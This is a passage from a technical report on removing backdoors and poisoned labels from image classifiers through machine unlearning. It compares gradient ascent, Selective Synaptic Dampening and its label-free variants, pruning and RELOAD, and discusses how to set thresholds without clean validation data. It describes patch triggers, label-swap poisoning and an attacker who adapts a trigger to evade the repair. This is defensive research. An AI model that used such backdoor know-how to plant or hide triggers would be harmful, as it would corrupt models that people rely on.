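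Most methods, including Scrub, Bad Teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor and kept the model's accuracy, but five failed. One of the five, L-CODEC, made the model assign every image to class zero, which left it with 10% accuracy and let the attack succeed almost every time.

The methods ranked differently on flipped labels. FCS and NIU, two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, were among the best with 2,500 flipped labels but among the five that failed against the backdoor. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the backdoor but damaged the model when unlearning flipped labels. Results also varied with the amount of poison. $\ell_1$-sparsity, which fine-tunes with a penalty on large parameters, still reproduced many of the wrong labels when there were 2,500 of them, but gave the best balance of all the methods when there were 5,000.

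$\ell_1$-sparsity succeeds against the backdoor even though it trains only on the retained set. Its penalty pulls every parameter towards zero, including those that training on clean images does not correct, so it may weaken a backdoor that plain fine-tuning would leave intact.

The MUBox results look much better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, probably in large part because of the choice of attack. The MUBox patch is conspicuous and comes with a wrong label, so a method can push the model away from that label directly, whereas the recorded labels in Witches' Brew and Gaussian poisoning are correct. Li and colleagues also measured the backdoor only by clean accuracy and poison success rate, so their experiment does not show that the methods achieved healing.

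### When gradient ascent moves the model the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that gradient ascent, which seems the most direct way to undo training, often fails because the samples to be removed resemble the ones the model should keep.

Their simplest case is a set of clean samples drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without them treats them like any other unseen images, so it classifies them about as accurately as the test set. With $S_f$ the samples to be removed, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ the retrained model's accuracy on the test set and on $S_f$, the chance of a gap of at least $t$ is bounded by

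$$\Pr\left(\left|\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_f\right| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2|S_f|t^2}.$$

For 500 samples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points is below one in 10,000. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on these samples by design, which moves the model away from the retrained one. It also lowers accuracy on test images, because they come from the same distribution.

They then show in a logistic regression that the error can begin with the first step. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 samples, of which the developer wants to remove 100. A certain feature, which always points to the same label, occurs in 100 of the 900 samples to be kept and in five of those to be removed. Under their assumptions, the weight $w$ that the model gives this feature satisfies

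$$w e^{w} = \frac{s}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and $s$ depends on how common the feature is. A larger $s$ means a larger weight.

- For the original model, $s = 105/1000 = 0.105$.
- For the retrained model, $s = 100/900 \approx 0.111$.
- For a method that combines ordinary training on the kept samples with gradient ascent on the others, $s = 100/900 - 5/100 \approx 0.061$.

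Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the feature is a little more common among the kept samples, but the combined method lowers it. Stopping early doesn't help, since every step takes the model further from the retrained one. The developer would have done better to leave the model alone. The proof requires that the feature be less common among the samples to be removed than among the rest, though not extremely rare. It also assumes that features fall into groups that do not overlap. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues drop this assumption for two features and find numerically that the harm still occurs over a wide range.

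In the main neural network experiments, the samples to be removed were clean, and gradient ascent usually either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs successfully removed ten random samples, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer could not know in advance.

How far this applies to poison depends on the labels. When the list is complete, every identified image has the patch and no retained image does, so $s$ is 0 for the retrained model and −1 for the combined method. Gradient ascent then starts in the right direction, by weakening the link between patch and label. But unless the penalty is strong, the equation has no solution for $s = -1$, and the weight keeps falling until the developer stops the process.

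Gaussian poisoning is similar to the case of random clean samples, because the noisy images are chosen at random from the training set and have correct labels. Gradient ascent on them trains the model not to classify a picture of a dog as a dog. This would explain why gradient ascent reduced the image model's accuracy to 62% in experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Witches' Brew has the same problem, because its altered images also have correct labels.

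### What changes when the list is incomplete

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers on language models use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, often for methods that only stop a model from giving certain answers. They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that set. They ran no experiments of their own, but use those of Pawelczyk and colleagues to recommend poisoning as a test. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model applies to new inputs, so it can survive even when the model no longer reproduces any of the poisoned samples. Yoon and colleagues recommend measuring the behaviour itself, for instance by how often the trigger works, then checking whether a little harmless fine-tuning brings it back.

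Their definition works when the list of poisoned data is complete. If the list is incomplete, the reference model is trained on the undiscovered poison and may have the backdoor itself. Yoon and colleagues accept more generally that a correctly unlearned model should keep any information that also occurs in the remaining data. By that standard, a method that preserved the backdoor could count as a success.

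Tests with a complete list are still useful for choosing a method, because a method that can't remove an attack when given every poisoned sample is unlikely to do so when given a tenth of them. Success with a complete list is much weaker evidence that a method will work with a partial one. Scrub and Bad Teacher both removed the patch in MUBox, but on CIFAR in the 2024 benchmark, Bad Teacher did poorly and Scrub needed most of the poison to be identified. For these two methods, the missing samples account for much of the failure.

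When a fast method fails at a discovery rate of 1, the developer can still fall back on retraining. At lower rates, retraining can fail too, because undiscovered poison remains in the data. That poison also makes fine-tuning riskier. Fine-tuning on a clean retained set may not move the parameters along the poisoned direction at all, but if the set still contains poison, some steps move them further along it.

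Gradient ascent on an incomplete list may also remove the influence of poisoned samples that the list misses. In a small example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues place four identical samples at one point and request the removal of two. Gradient ascent on those two exactly cancels ordinary training on the other two, so the model ignores all four and learns the wrong boundary. Ignoring the other two is an error if they are clean, but it is what the developer wants if they are poisoned samples that the developer missed. Repair from a partial list therefore depends on finding something that the identified and undiscovered poisoned samples share and the clean data lacks, such as a common trigger.

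## Weakening the parameters that the poison depends on

If the identified poisoned samples act on the same parameters as the unidentified ones, shrinking those parameters removes the effect of both. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), the method in the 2024 benchmark that only edits parameters, depends on this overlap. Jack Foster, Stefan Schoepf and Alexandra Brintrup introduced SSD in 2023 for deletion requests, then adapted it to poisoning in *Potion*.

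### How SSD selects and shrinks parameters

SSD involves no training. The developer measures how much each parameter matters to the identified set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately to the identified set.

The measure is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistic for how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. (The full matrix also covers every pair of parameters, which is far too many to compute for a network with millions of them.) To estimate it for one parameter, the developer takes the gradient of the model's error on each sample with respect to that parameter, squares it, and averages over the samples. With $\theta_i$ for the parameter and $\ell$ for the error, its importance for a set $S$ is

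$$F_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x,y;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A high value means a small change to the parameter would change the error on these samples a lot. Squaring the gradients prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. The labels $y$ are the recorded ones, so the error on a poisoned image is measured against the attacker's label.

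SSD then compares the two importances:

$$r_i = \frac{F_i(S_f)}{F_i(S_{tr})}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\left(\dfrac{\lambda}{r_i},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } r_i > \kappa,\\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The selection threshold $\kappa$ determines which parameters SSD changes, and $\lambda$ determines how much it shrinks them. (Both papers write α for this threshold, but this report uses α only for the discovery rate.) The minimum ensures that SSD never enlarges a parameter.

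Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, with $\kappa = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, and that for now the comparison data contains no poison. The first weight responds to the white patch. Its importance is 0.08 for the identified set and 0.0001 for the comparison data, a ratio of 800, so SSD multiplies it by 1/800 and reduces it to about 0.0006. The second weight helps the network recognise wheels. Its importance is 0.002 for the identified set and 0.001 for the comparison data, a ratio of 2, so it keeps its value. If the developer lowered $\kappa$ to 1, SSD would also halve the second weight, and the network would become worse at recognising trucks.

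The example also shows how SSD can repair a model without knowing any correct labels. In a patched picture of a truck, the network still detects the wheels and the boxy outline, but the patch raises the score for "airplane" above the score for "truck". Once SSD reduces the patch's effect to almost nothing, "truck" has the highest score again.

### Why the undiscovered poison does little harm

The training data still contains poisoned images that the developer has missed, and the patch weight matters to those images too. These images lead Scrub and Bad Teacher to protect the backdoor. Schoepf and colleagues argue that SSD doesn't protect it, because poison makes up so little of the training data that averaging dilutes its influence on the importances.

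The two weights show how far this holds. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the patch weight's importance for the training data is no longer 0.0001 but

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.08 \approx 0.0009,$$

and its ratio falls from 800 to 89. The wheel weight's ratio barely changes, from 2 to 1.98. Contamination therefore does affect the calculation, but a threshold of 10 still separates the two weights. In general, if a weight would have the ratio $r$ against clean data and a share $p$ of the training data is poisoned, its ratio becomes

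$$\frac{r}{1-p+pr}.$$

This always rises with $r$, so contamination compresses the ratios without changing their order. It also caps them at $1/p$, which is 100 when 1% of the data is poisoned and 10 when 10% is. More poison therefore narrows the gap between the ratios of the weights that SSD should shrink and those of the weights it should leave alone. The calculation assumes that the identified images are typical of all the poisoned ones, but a handful of images may give higher or lower ratios by chance.

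Clean images don't protect retraining from the missed poisoned images, because they do nothing to weaken the link between patch and label. They do help SSD, which averages each weight's importance over the training data. The patch weight has little effect on the error for clean images, so each one lowers the weight's average importance and makes SSD more likely to select it. SSD also takes no training steps, so the model can't relearn the link from the missed images afterwards.

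### Results in the 2024 benchmark

At each discovery rate, Goel and colleagues tried ten thresholds between 0.1 and one million, each with five values of $\lambda$ from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it. As with Scrub, they chose the best combination by giving equal weight to clean accuracy and to changed answers on the identified images.

On both CIFAR datasets, SSD removed the patch backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, and also at higher discovery rates. The result held when the attacker had poisoned 100 or 1,000 images instead of 500. On PCam, the two-class set of lymph node scans, SSD also worked at low discovery rates. The repaired models even correctly classified poisoned images from their own training data. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer could use such a model to relabel the poisoned data.

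However, the repair also made the models less accurate on clean images. Averaged over all discovery rates, clean accuracy fell by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5% to about 81.6%, which nearly doubles the error rate. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 3.25 points, from 73.8% to about 70.5%. Schoepf and colleagues note that accuracy sometimes dropped by as much as 20 points, and they consider SSD too unreliable for practical use in this form. They attribute some of the loss to the rule for choosing settings.

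The results depended heavily on those settings. Some combinations removed the backdoor at every discovery rate, while others left it largely intact. Among the combinations that best preserved clean accuracy, only a few removed the backdoor well. A developer who picked a threshold without a good way to test it would risk either keeping the backdoor or damaging the model.

SSD did not reduce interclass confusion. On CIFAR-10, no setting raised accuracy on cats and dogs above the original model's at any discovery rate, even when SSD received every swapped image. SSD also lowered accuracy on the other classes by an average of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100.

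### Why a patch is easier to remove than swapped labels

Goel and colleagues suspected that a patch backdoor depends on a few parameters, whereas interclass confusion is spread over many. To check, they computed the ratio $r_i$ for every parameter and plotted histograms for both manipulations. With the patch, a few weights had ratios far above the rest, as high as 800, while no weight reached 200 with interclass confusion.

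A network needs some weights to detect the patch, and training on clean images doesn't give those weights another use. But a cat labelled "dog" has the same ears and fur as one labelled "cat". The weights that matter for images with swapped labels therefore also matter for correctly labelled ones, which keeps the ratios lower. Shrinking these weights also makes the network worse at recognising cats.

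The histograms fit this explanation but don't prove it. On CIFAR-10, the swapped labels affected ten times as much of the training data as the patch did. Unless the list was complete, this alone would lower the ratios, because more bad data would remain in the comparison set. But SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both manipulations affected 1% of the data, so the amount of contamination can't explain the whole difference.

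SSD probably failed in the interclass experiments because the network had never learned a sound boundary between the two classes. Shrinking weights can remove a wrong association, but it can't teach the network a new distinction. In a patched truck, by contrast, the evidence for "truck" is intact once the patch loses its influence. The lower ratios don't fully explain the failure, because a weight with a ratio of 150 is still an obvious candidate for shrinking.

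Other experiments support the view that SSD needs the samples it unlearns to have something unusual in common. In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, it did poorly against Gaussian poisoning, where each poisoned image has its own noise pattern. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* used SSD to unlearn a random tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, which were clean and had nothing to set them apart. The model then labelled only 1% of the remaining training images correctly, no better than guessing among 100 classes. In the same test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining images averaged 20% and varied widely between runs. Better settings might have avoided the collapse, but when no weight stands out, any threshold low enough to have an effect will also select weights that the model needs for the rest of the data.

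An attacker who knew about SSD might exploit this by designing a trigger that relies on the same weights as ordinary images. Goel and colleagues say that corrective methods should withstand attackers who know how the repair works, but their experiments include only the simple patch and interclass confusion.

### Measuring importance without labels

SSD can make a thoroughly learned backdoor seem unimportant because it measures importance using the squared gradients of the error. A network that has learned a poisoned image well makes almost no error against the attacker's label, so the gradients are also almost zero. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the score of the recorded class is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that class. At $p = 0.999$ this is −0.001, and its square is one millionth. At $p = 0.9$ the square is 10,000 times larger. A few poorly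 learned images can therefore dominate the average for the training data.

This may explain what happened when Schoepf and colleagues gave SSD only one poisoned image. On CIFAR, average accuracy did not change on either clean or triggered images. On ImageNet with the fixed patch, accuracy on triggered images rose only from 11.0% to 12.4% of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. In their own search for a threshold, the researchers kept $\lambda$ at 1, so the formula could shrink only weights whose ratio was above 1. If the network had learned the image so well that every ratio was below 1, no threshold in that search would have had any effect.

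Foster and colleagues had already developed a version of SSD that avoids the error, which they call Loss-Free SSD, or LF. As Schoepf and colleagues describe it, LF takes its measure from work on continual learning, where the aim is to find the parameters that a network must preserve when it learns a new task. If one parameter changes by a small amount, the network's output changes by roughly that amount times the output's gradient with respect to the parameter. A parameter is therefore important if this gradient is large. Because the output is a list of numbers, one for each class, LF summarises it by its squared length:

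$$\Omega_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

These values replace $F_i$ in the SSD formula, and the selection and shrinking work as before. The measure doesn't use labels, so it doesn't matter whether the recorded label is right or how well the network has learned it.

### XLF and the problem of tiny denominators

LF still damages models. Schoepf and colleagues think this happens because the ratio divides by a weight's estimated importance for the training data, so a small error in that estimate can change the ratio greatly. Suppose a weight's true importance is 0.001 for both sets, so its ratio should be 1. If the estimate for the training data is 0.00001, the ratio becomes 100, and the method nearly deletes a weight that the network needs. Such errors are most likely for parameters that matter mainly to unusual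 inputs, because the data contains few examples from which to estimate their importance.

One remedy would be to estimate importance more accurately. The researchers rejected this because of the cost, and cite an earlier method that took much longer than full retraining and still did worse than SSD. They instead made the estimates less extreme by dropping the square from LF's formula. The resulting method, XLF, uses the length of the output itself:

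$$\Omega_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

The chain rule shows what this changes. Since

$$\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} = 2\,\lVert f\rVert\,\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert}{\partial \theta_i},$$

LF multiplies each image's contribution by twice the length of its output, and XLF doesn't. If a parameter affects the length equally for two images with outputs of length 5 and 20, LF counts the second image four times as much as the first, while XLF counts them equally. If all outputs had the same length, this factor would cancel in the ratio and the two methods would select the same parameters, so the change matters only to the extent that some images produce much longer outputs than others.

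To support their choice, Schoepf and colleagues generated random outputs and compared the distributions of importance for different powers of the length. The square gave heavier tails than the plain length, meaning more values were far from typical. The cube gave even heavier tails, and the square root also gave a heavy tail. But the outputs of trained networks are not random numbers, so the simulation illustrates the idea and does not show that heavy tails caused the damage.

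The direct comparison of LF and XLF is better evidence for the change itself, because both methods used the same procedure to search for a threshold. The healing columns below give accuracy on triggered test images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The other columns give the change in clean accuracy in percentage points. All figures are averages over discovery rates from 0.1 to 1 and three amounts of poison.

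| Dataset and trigger | Healing, LF | Healing, XLF | Clean accuracy, LF | Clean accuracy, XLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fixed patch | 92.5% | 93.7% | −2.62 | −1.41 |
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 96.6% | 97.3% | −0.91 | −0.51 |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 74.2% | 80.8% | −5.98 | −2.13 |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 97.0% | 97.7% | −2.19 | −1.55 |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 70.2% | 70.8% | −0.36 | −0.36 |
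| ImageNet, sine wave | 67.2% | 68.0% | −0.81 | −0.71 |

XLF healed slightly more than LF in every row, but the difference was about one point except for the sine wave on Imagenette. Its main advantage is a smaller loss of clean accuracy, which on CIFAR was a little over half of LF's.

XLF's advantage seems to come from preventing most of the runs in which LF severely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR, the change in clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.0 points for LF and 0.9 for XLF. For the sine wave on Imagenette, the standard deviations were 15.6 and 2.2. LF lost an average of 6 points there, and such a large spread around that average suggests modest losses in most runs and severe losses in a few. One would expect XLF to prevent most of the severe losses if they came from wrongly selected weights.

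On CIFAR-100, where the network was much larger, the two methods gave similar results. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the relevant parameters are easier to isolate in a network with many spare ones. The near ties on ImageNet with a large Vision Transformer are weaker evidence for this explanation, because the two methods differed clearly on Imagenette with the same network.

With only one identified image, neither method was consistently better. On CIFAR, XLF healed 68% and LF 61%. On Imagenette, LF healed more, with 81% to XLF's 72% for the fixed patch and 30% to 24% for the sine wave. LF also did better on CIFAR when the researchers searched for the threshold in smaller steps. A more stable measure of importance for the training data may not help much here, because one image gives such a noisy estimate of importance for the identified set.

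### Pruning neurons with clean data

Security researchers had removed backdoors by disabling parts of a network before anyone applied SSD to the problem. Goel and colleagues cite this as a precedent for SSD's success, since both approaches assume that a small part of the network links the trigger to the wrong label.

In the simplest form of pruning, a defender runs clean images through the network and records how active each neuron is. A neuron that is almost inactive on all of them contributes little to ordinary predictions and may detect a trigger. The defender removes the least active neurons first and stops when accuracy on clean images begins to fall. Neural Cleanse (2019) first searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to the same class. If the search finds one, the defender has an approximate copy of the trigger and can remove the neurons that respond to it.

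Pruning and SSD require different information:

| Method | Poisoned examples | Other data | Labels for choosing what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning silent neurons | None | Images known to be clean | None |
| SSD | Some | The training data, including missed poison | The recorded ones |
| LF and XLF | Some | The training data, including missed poison | None |

Pruning needs only clean images, so it suits a developer who suspects a backdoor but has no example of it. The clean images have to be reliable, because a few triggered images among them could activate the neurons that the developer is looking for. A developer who has audited a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and recognised every poisoned image has about 4,950 clean images to use. A developer working from a tip-off has some poisoned images but no assurance that the rest are clean. SSD suits this case better, although if the tip-off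 covers only one of several triggers, the ratios will point only to the weights for that trigger.

Poisoned examples also give a more specific signal than clean ones. A neuron that is silent on the clean sample may respond to a rare but legitimate feature missing from that sample, whereas a high ratio in SSD shows that a weight matters to images identified as bad. SSD also changes individual weights instead of whole neurons, so it can weaken one connection without changing the neuron's others. Neither approach is suited to interclass confusion, in which no neuron or small set of weights is responsible for only the wrong labels.

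### Resetting parameters and training again

RELOAD, the method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also selects parameters by comparing gradients, but it resets them to random values and retrains instead of shrinking them.

The paper's main concern is that companies often keep personal data for months after a deletion request, because their unlearning methods need it. RELOAD allows them to delete the data at once, provided they have saved one gradient from the end of training. Write $g(S)$ for the gradient of the total error on a set $S$. Since the total error is a sum over samples,

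$$g(S_f) = g(S_{tr}) - g(S_{tr} \setminus S_f).$$

The company saves the training-set gradient $g(S_{tr})$ when training ends. After deleting the requested data, it computes the gradient on the remaining data and subtracts it from $g(S_{tr})$ to get the gradient for the deleted data. A developer repairing a poisoned model still has the identified samples and can compute their gradient directly, so only the later steps matter for that repair.

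RELOAD first takes one step of gradient ascent, which moves every parameter slightly away from the identified samples. It then gives each parameter a "knowledge value",

$$KV_i = \frac{|g_i(S_f)| + \varepsilon}{|g_i(S_{tr})| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It resets a fixed share of the parameters, starting with those that have the lowest values.

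RELOAD's rule is nearly the reverse of SSD's, which shrinks parameters to which the error on the identified set is unusually sensitive. RELOAD resets parameters with an unusually small gradient for that set, on the reasoning that training has already fitted them closely to it. If the whole training set has a gradient of 1 at each of two weights, and the identified samples have a gradient of 0.01 at the first and 0.5 at the second, the knowledge values are about 0.01 and 0.5. RELOAD therefore resets the first weight before the second.

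The two rules can select the same weight, because SSD squares each sample's gradient before averaging, while RELOAD sums the gradients first. If half the poisoned images push a weight up and the other half push it down, the weight has a high importance in SSD and a low knowledge value in RELOAD, so both methods would choose it. But a weight unrelated to the patch also has a small gradient for the patched images. Dividing by the gradient for the whole training set should help to tell the two apart, but that gradient is also close to zero at the end of training. The RELOAD paper acknowledges that the denominator then approaches the constant $\varepsilon$ for every parameter and argues that this leaves the ranking intact. The ranking then depends only on $|g_i(S_f)|$, and irrelevant weights may rank lowest. The knowledge value may therefore be a poor guide to where the poison is, although the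 paper reports that every component of RELOAD proved essential when the researchers tested them separately.

In an experiment on photographs of house numbers, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise digits and used RELOAD to remove the class "8". After the ascent step, the model's top prediction for a test image of an 8 was still "8". After the reset, it assigned almost every image to a single class. The last step, training on the retained set, restored the other classes, and the model no longer predicted "8" for any image. RELOAD is thus closer to retraining than SSD is, and it takes longer than SSD. In the paper's CIFAR privacy experiments with a ResNet-18, removing a random tenth of the data took 12% to 26% of the time for full retraining, compared with about 1% for SSD.

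Unlearning the digit eight is easier than removing a backdoor with an incomplete list of the poisoned images, because the retained set contains no eights that could bring the class back. RELOAD still kept its high corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned images, at every discovery rate from 0.1 to 1. The paper also reports that RELOAD succeeded below a discovery rate of 0.8 in every corrective case it covers. Bad Teacher did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 but needed much more computation.

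The test conditions, along with the small amount of poison, may help explain why the final training step did not restore the backdoor. An appendix describes a version of the corrective experiments in which, unlike in the 2024 benchmark, the researchers corrected the identified samples and returned them to the retained set. If the main results come from that version, RELOAD had information that a developer often lacks, such as what a poisoned image looked like before the attacker altered it. For the patch, this would add only ten clean images at a discovery rate of 0.1, too few to explain the result by themselves. The corrections could matter much more for swapped labels, because each corrected image would add a correct label as well as remove a wrong one.

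## Choosing how strongly to unlearn without clean validation data

SSD and its variants work only with a suitable threshold. Researchers can look for one by testing each repaired model on clean images and on images with the trigger. A developer with only a partial list of the poisoned data usually can't run that test, and the data available for a substitute test still contains poison.

### Accuracy on contaminated data

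Suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 images for validation. Ten of them have the white patch and the label "airplane", though none shows an airplane. The poisoned model classifies 900 of the 990 clean images correctly and all ten patched images as airplanes, so its accuracy against the recorded labels is 91%.

The table compares this model with two edited versions. The healed model no longer has the backdoor and labels nine of the ten patched images correctly. The damaged model still has the backdoor and makes ten more mistakes on clean images.

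| Model | Clean images correct (of 990) | Patched images given the recorded label (of 10) | Accuracy against recorded labels | Accuracy against true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 900 | 10 | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Healed | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Damaged | 890 | 10 | 90.0% | 89.0% |

The healed and damaged models have the same accuracy on the recorded labels, and both score lower than the original. A developer who chose by this measure would keep the original model, with its backdoor. A larger validation set wouldn't help, because it would contain the same proportion of poison. The distortion is only one percentage point here because 1% of the images are poisoned. In the interclass confusion experiment on CIFAR-10, 10% of the labels are wrong, so a model that labelled every image correctly would score only 90%.

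Some developers do have clean data, such as the roughly 4,950 images that pass a careful audit of a random tenth of CIFAR-10. These images are enough to measure utility, but none has the trigger, so accuracy on them doesn't depend on whether the backdoor remains.

To measure healing, the developer could correctly relabel the 50 identified images and compare the repaired model's answers with the new labels. This is quick for photographs of trucks, but lymph node scans need a pathologist. Goel and colleagues point out that the correct labels for the identified set may not be known. SSD also uses the identified images to select weights, so the model may do better on them than on the images the developer missed. Holding some back for testing would give a fairer estimate but leave fewer for the repair.

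### Rewarding changed predictions

Goel and colleagues call the choice of settings "a surprisingly tricky question". A developer who simply picks the model with the best validation accuracy may keep the backdoor, since the affected domain can be a small part of all inputs. Their rule adds a second term that doesn't need correct labels:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_f.$$

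Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}}$ is accuracy on a validation set, and $C_f$ is the share of identified images whose predicted class changes after unlearning. Contamination affects this score much less than it affects validation accuracy alone. With 1% poison, complete healing lowers the first term by at most half a point but raises the second by tens of points.

The second term measures healing only loosely, because changing the prediction for a patched image of a truck from "airplane" to "frog" counts as much as changing it from "airplane" to "truck". The rule also goes wrong when some of the triggered images already belonged to the attacker's target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is airplanes, so if the attacker patched images at random, about five of 50 identified images would show real airplanes. Their recorded label is correct, and a perfect repair would leave the model's prediction for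 them unchanged.

Suppose a perfectly repaired model has a validation accuracy of 90%. It changes 45 of the 50 predictions, so $C_f$ is also 90% and its score is 90. Now suppose stronger dampening produces a model that never predicts "airplane". All 50 predictions change. The model loses the airplanes that it used to recognise, about nine points of accuracy, so its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(81) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 90.5.$$

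The rule therefore prefers the model that can't recognise airplanes.

This may be partly why SSD lost so much clean accuracy in the 2024 benchmark. It lost about nine points on CIFAR-10, close to the ten points that one whole class is worth. On CIFAR-100, where it lost only about three points, each class makes up 1% of the images, so sacrificing the target class gains much less under the rule. However, Goel and colleagues don't break the loss down by class, and they used different networks for the two datasets.

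The equal weighting becomes harder to defend as the list gets shorter. With 50 identified images, one more changed prediction adds two points to $C_f$, which outweighs a loss of almost two points of validation accuracy. With five images, it outweighs a loss of almost 20 points. At low discovery rates, the rule can therefore select a severely damaged model because the prediction for one more image changed.

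### Setting the threshold by percentile

Another approach derives the threshold from the data instead of comparing finished models. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, developed a rule for doing this in SSD, so that companies could remove the effect of typing errors in their records without an expert to tune the method.

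They first reduced SSD's two settings to one by fixing the dampening constant $\lambda$ at 1, leaving only the selection threshold $\kappa$ to choose. They did this because, in a search over both settings to remove the class "rocket" from a CIFAR-100 model, $\kappa$ had a large effect on the result, but $\lambda$ made little difference unless it was zero, in which case accuracy dropped sharply.

No single threshold $\kappa$ worked for every task. For the rocket class in CIFAR-100, thresholds from about 10 to 80 removed the class and preserved accuracy on the rest. For the same rocket images in CIFAR-20, where rockets belong to a broader class of vehicles, only thresholds from 5 to 25 worked, so a threshold of 50 would work only in CIFAR-100. A threshold that suited several CIFAR-100 classes reduced accuracy on the remaining data from 76% to 44% when used to remove the "baby" class.

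Their method, Adaptive SSD, ranks the parameters by their importance ratio $r_i$ and selects a fixed share from the top. It sets $\kappa$ to the $p$-th percentile of the ratios, with

$$p = 100 - \log\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|S_f|}{|S_{tr}|}\right).$$

The logarithm makes the number of selected parameters grow more slowly than the number of samples. Schoepf and colleagues reason that similar samples share parameters, so forgetting all the rockets together should require fewer changes than forgetting each one separately. They also cite work suggesting that a few classes, and a few kinds of image within each class, are very common, while many others are rare.

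For 50 identified images among 50,000, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.001, so the rule takes the logarithm of 1.1. The paper doesn't give the base. The natural logarithm, which is what "log" means in most programming languages, gives 0.095. The threshold is then the 99.905th percentile, and the method selects about 4,800 parameters in a network of five million. Base 10 gives 0.041, and the method selects about 2,100.

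| Identified images (of 50,000) | Parameters selected, natural logarithm | Parameters selected, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.0009% |
| 50 | 0.095% | 0.041% |
| 500 | 0.69% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 1.04% |

The rule suits complete lists better than partial ones. Suppose an attacker has planted 500 patched images. If the developer finds all 500, the rule selects about seven times as many parameters as it would if they found only 50. But the network and its backdoor are the same in both cases, so the same number of parameters need weakening.

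The size of the identified set can be a poor guide to how strongly to unlearn, even when the set is complete. Schoepf and colleagues tested the rule on small networks trained on an online retailer's delivery records to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late. They mislabelled records at random and gave the method all of them. With 2.5% of the labels wrong, the rule raised the largest network's test accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1%. With 10% wrong, it lowered that network's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.5%, while the smallest network lost only about 0.1 percentage points. The rule selects the same share of parameters in large and small networks and doesn't check the result.

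### Searching with the identified set

In *Potion*, the same three researchers added such a check. They call their procedure Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN). It searches for a suitable threshold by watching how the model's answers on the identified images change:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy on the identified set against the recorded labels, which are the attacker's.
2. Use the percentile rule to set a first threshold, and shrink the parameters above it.
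3. Measure accuracy on the identified set again.
4. If it is still too high, lower the threshold so that more parameters shrink, and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy has fallen below a set share of its original value.

Writing $\theta_0$ for the original parameters, $\theta_k$ for those after step $k$ of the search, and $\rho$ for the chosen share, the search stops at the first $k$ for which

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{S_f}(\theta_k) < \rho\,\mathrm{Acc}_{S_f}(\theta_0).$$

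For example, suppose the poisoned model gives the attacker's label to all 50 identified images and $\rho$ is 0.2, so the limit is $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ images. If 48 images still get that label after the first step and 41 after the second, the search continues. If six get it after the third, the search stops because six is below the limit.

The goal is low accuracy on the identified poisoned samples because their recorded labels are wrong. The developer doesn't need to know the correct labels, and the search doesn't use accuracy on the contaminated retained set. The search limits damage indirectly, by changing few parameters at first and stopping soon after the model largely stops predicting the attacker's label.

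Schoepf and colleagues include a margin they call an "over-forgetting buffer". If the search stopped at the first changed prediction, it might weaken the trigger only enough to affect the images on which it was least reliable. Requiring a larger drop makes it more likely that the trigger has also stopped working on the missed images.

The procedure is also fast, because the developer can do the slowest step, estimating each parameter's importance for the full training data, once and store the values. After that, each threshold requires only shrinking parameters and testing the model on the identified images. Repeating the whole repair for each of the 50 combinations of settings in Goel and colleagues' search would take 90 minutes, at the 1.8 minutes they reported for one SSD repair, which is longer than retraining. With PTN, the developer can also try several thresholds in parallel.

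### How well the search works

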